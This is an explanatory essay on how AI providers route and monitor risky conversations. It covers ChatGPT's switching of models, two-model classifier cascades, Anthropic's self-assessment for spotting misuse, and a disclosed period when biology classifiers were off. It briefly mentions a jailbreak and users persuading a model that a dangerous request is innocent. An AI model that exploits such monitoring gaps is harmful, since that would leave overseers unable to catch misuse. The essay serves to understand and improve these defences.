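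This is nearly the reverse of Claude's arrangement because the type of harm is different. When someone asks for help with a pathogen, a less capable model is safer because it can provide less dangerous information. But a careless reply could harm a person in distress, who is safer with a more careful model. Sending every flagged message to the same model would be wrong for one of these cases, which is another problem with "general_harms".

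The user loses less information from a false alarm in ChatGPT, but people still objected. Many had chosen GPT-4o because they liked how it talked to them, and they noticed when another model took over. Later that September, in the statement that Willison reproduced in 2025, the head of ChatGPT said that the switch was temporary and decided anew for each message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. But a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it, while Claude's apps label each switched answer.

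Deciding separately for each message limits the damage from a false alarm, because someone who quotes a sad song lyric can return to the usual model with the next message. But a person in crisis is still at risk after they change the subject. If they mention suicidal thoughts and then ask for help with a letter, the router should still take the earlier message into account. In principle it can, because OpenAI says the router bases its choice on the context of the conversation. However, Peart and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can have the earlier messages and still fail to connect them.

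Each company's approach might suit the other's problem. Claude's API keeps the conversation with the second model, even though a chemistry student's next question is probably harmless. ChatGPT's switch is temporary, but distress often lasts longer than one message.

OpenAI also announced that it would notify parents who had linked their account to their teenager's if its system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. A false alarm could reveal a private conversation to a parent, and a miss could leave a teenager without help, so the threshold that suits switching models may be wrong for notifying parents. The announcement gives no error rates for either. Independent tests such as Transluce's show how whole assistants treat simulated users in crisis, but they can't measure how many real users in distress a router missed.

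### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Smaller platforms face the same choice with less money. In October 2026, the nonprofit ROOST and the company Musubi published a guide to choosing and routing open safety models. Ponak and colleagues open the guide with a false alarm from 1996, when a profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up for AOL because the town's name contains a swear word. They advise operators to compare models on accuracy under their own policy, cost at their scale, speed, and how easily they can change the model's behaviour when the policy changes. The guide also covers how to set thresholds, when to pass a message from a small model to a larger one, and when one model is enough.

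A cascade of two models works because most messages are easy to classify. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful. A small filter with a loose threshold flags 98 of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones, so the larger model reads only 10,088 messages. If the larger model catches 90% of the harmful messages it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system finds 88 harmful messages and raises 100 false alarms. Nearly half of its final flags are correct, compared with fewer than 1% of the filter's.

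As with the hybrid intent detectors, the larger model can't catch a harmful message that the filter lets through. This is the main reason to prefer a single model when it is fast and cheap enough to check every message. Models that process a policy quickly, such as PolicyLM, may make that possible on more platforms.

OpenAI recommends its own policy-reading models for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where a clear explanation matters more than speed. New harms usually fit the second category because they have few examples. But the operator still needs a way to route inputs involving them to the slower model.

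*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid the small filter. After Claude responds, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

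On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harms that both missed. If a user has persuaded Claude that a dangerous request is innocent, Claude may also repeat that mistake when it assesses the conversation.

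Self-assessment happens after the answer, so it can't replace a classifier that blocks a request in time, but it can show where such classifiers fail. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and helped improve the other classifiers.

### Harms that nobody reports

The public record of Fable 5 contains many examples of false alarms and very few of misses, because users have more reason to report false alarms. Someone who gets a worse answer to a question about a blood test may complain, and Anthropic's apps have a button for doing so, but someone who gets useful help with an attack has good reason to keep quiet. The Amazon jailbreak became public because researchers were looking for it and reported what they found.

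Even false alarms can go unnoticed when users reach Claude through another company's product. The API returns a refusal as a successful response with a special stop reason, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic advises developers to log refusals separately. Without those logs, customers may receive nothing useful while the developer's monitoring shows no problem.

The clearest example of an unseen gap came from a setting rather than a classifier error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record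 of flagged messages to review.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the kinds of harm that Sonnet 5 could recognise from its instructions, but the search could not rule out harms that the model also failed to recognise.

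Anthropic did not consider these platforms in its previous risk report, published in February. The company now says that finding this gap makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. Readers of the February report could not have known about the gap, and they know now only because Anthropic chose to publish what it found.

Anthropic also left information out of the August report. It gave a Claude model access to internal documents and asked it to review part of the draft. The model criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's record looks worse partly because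 more of it is public.
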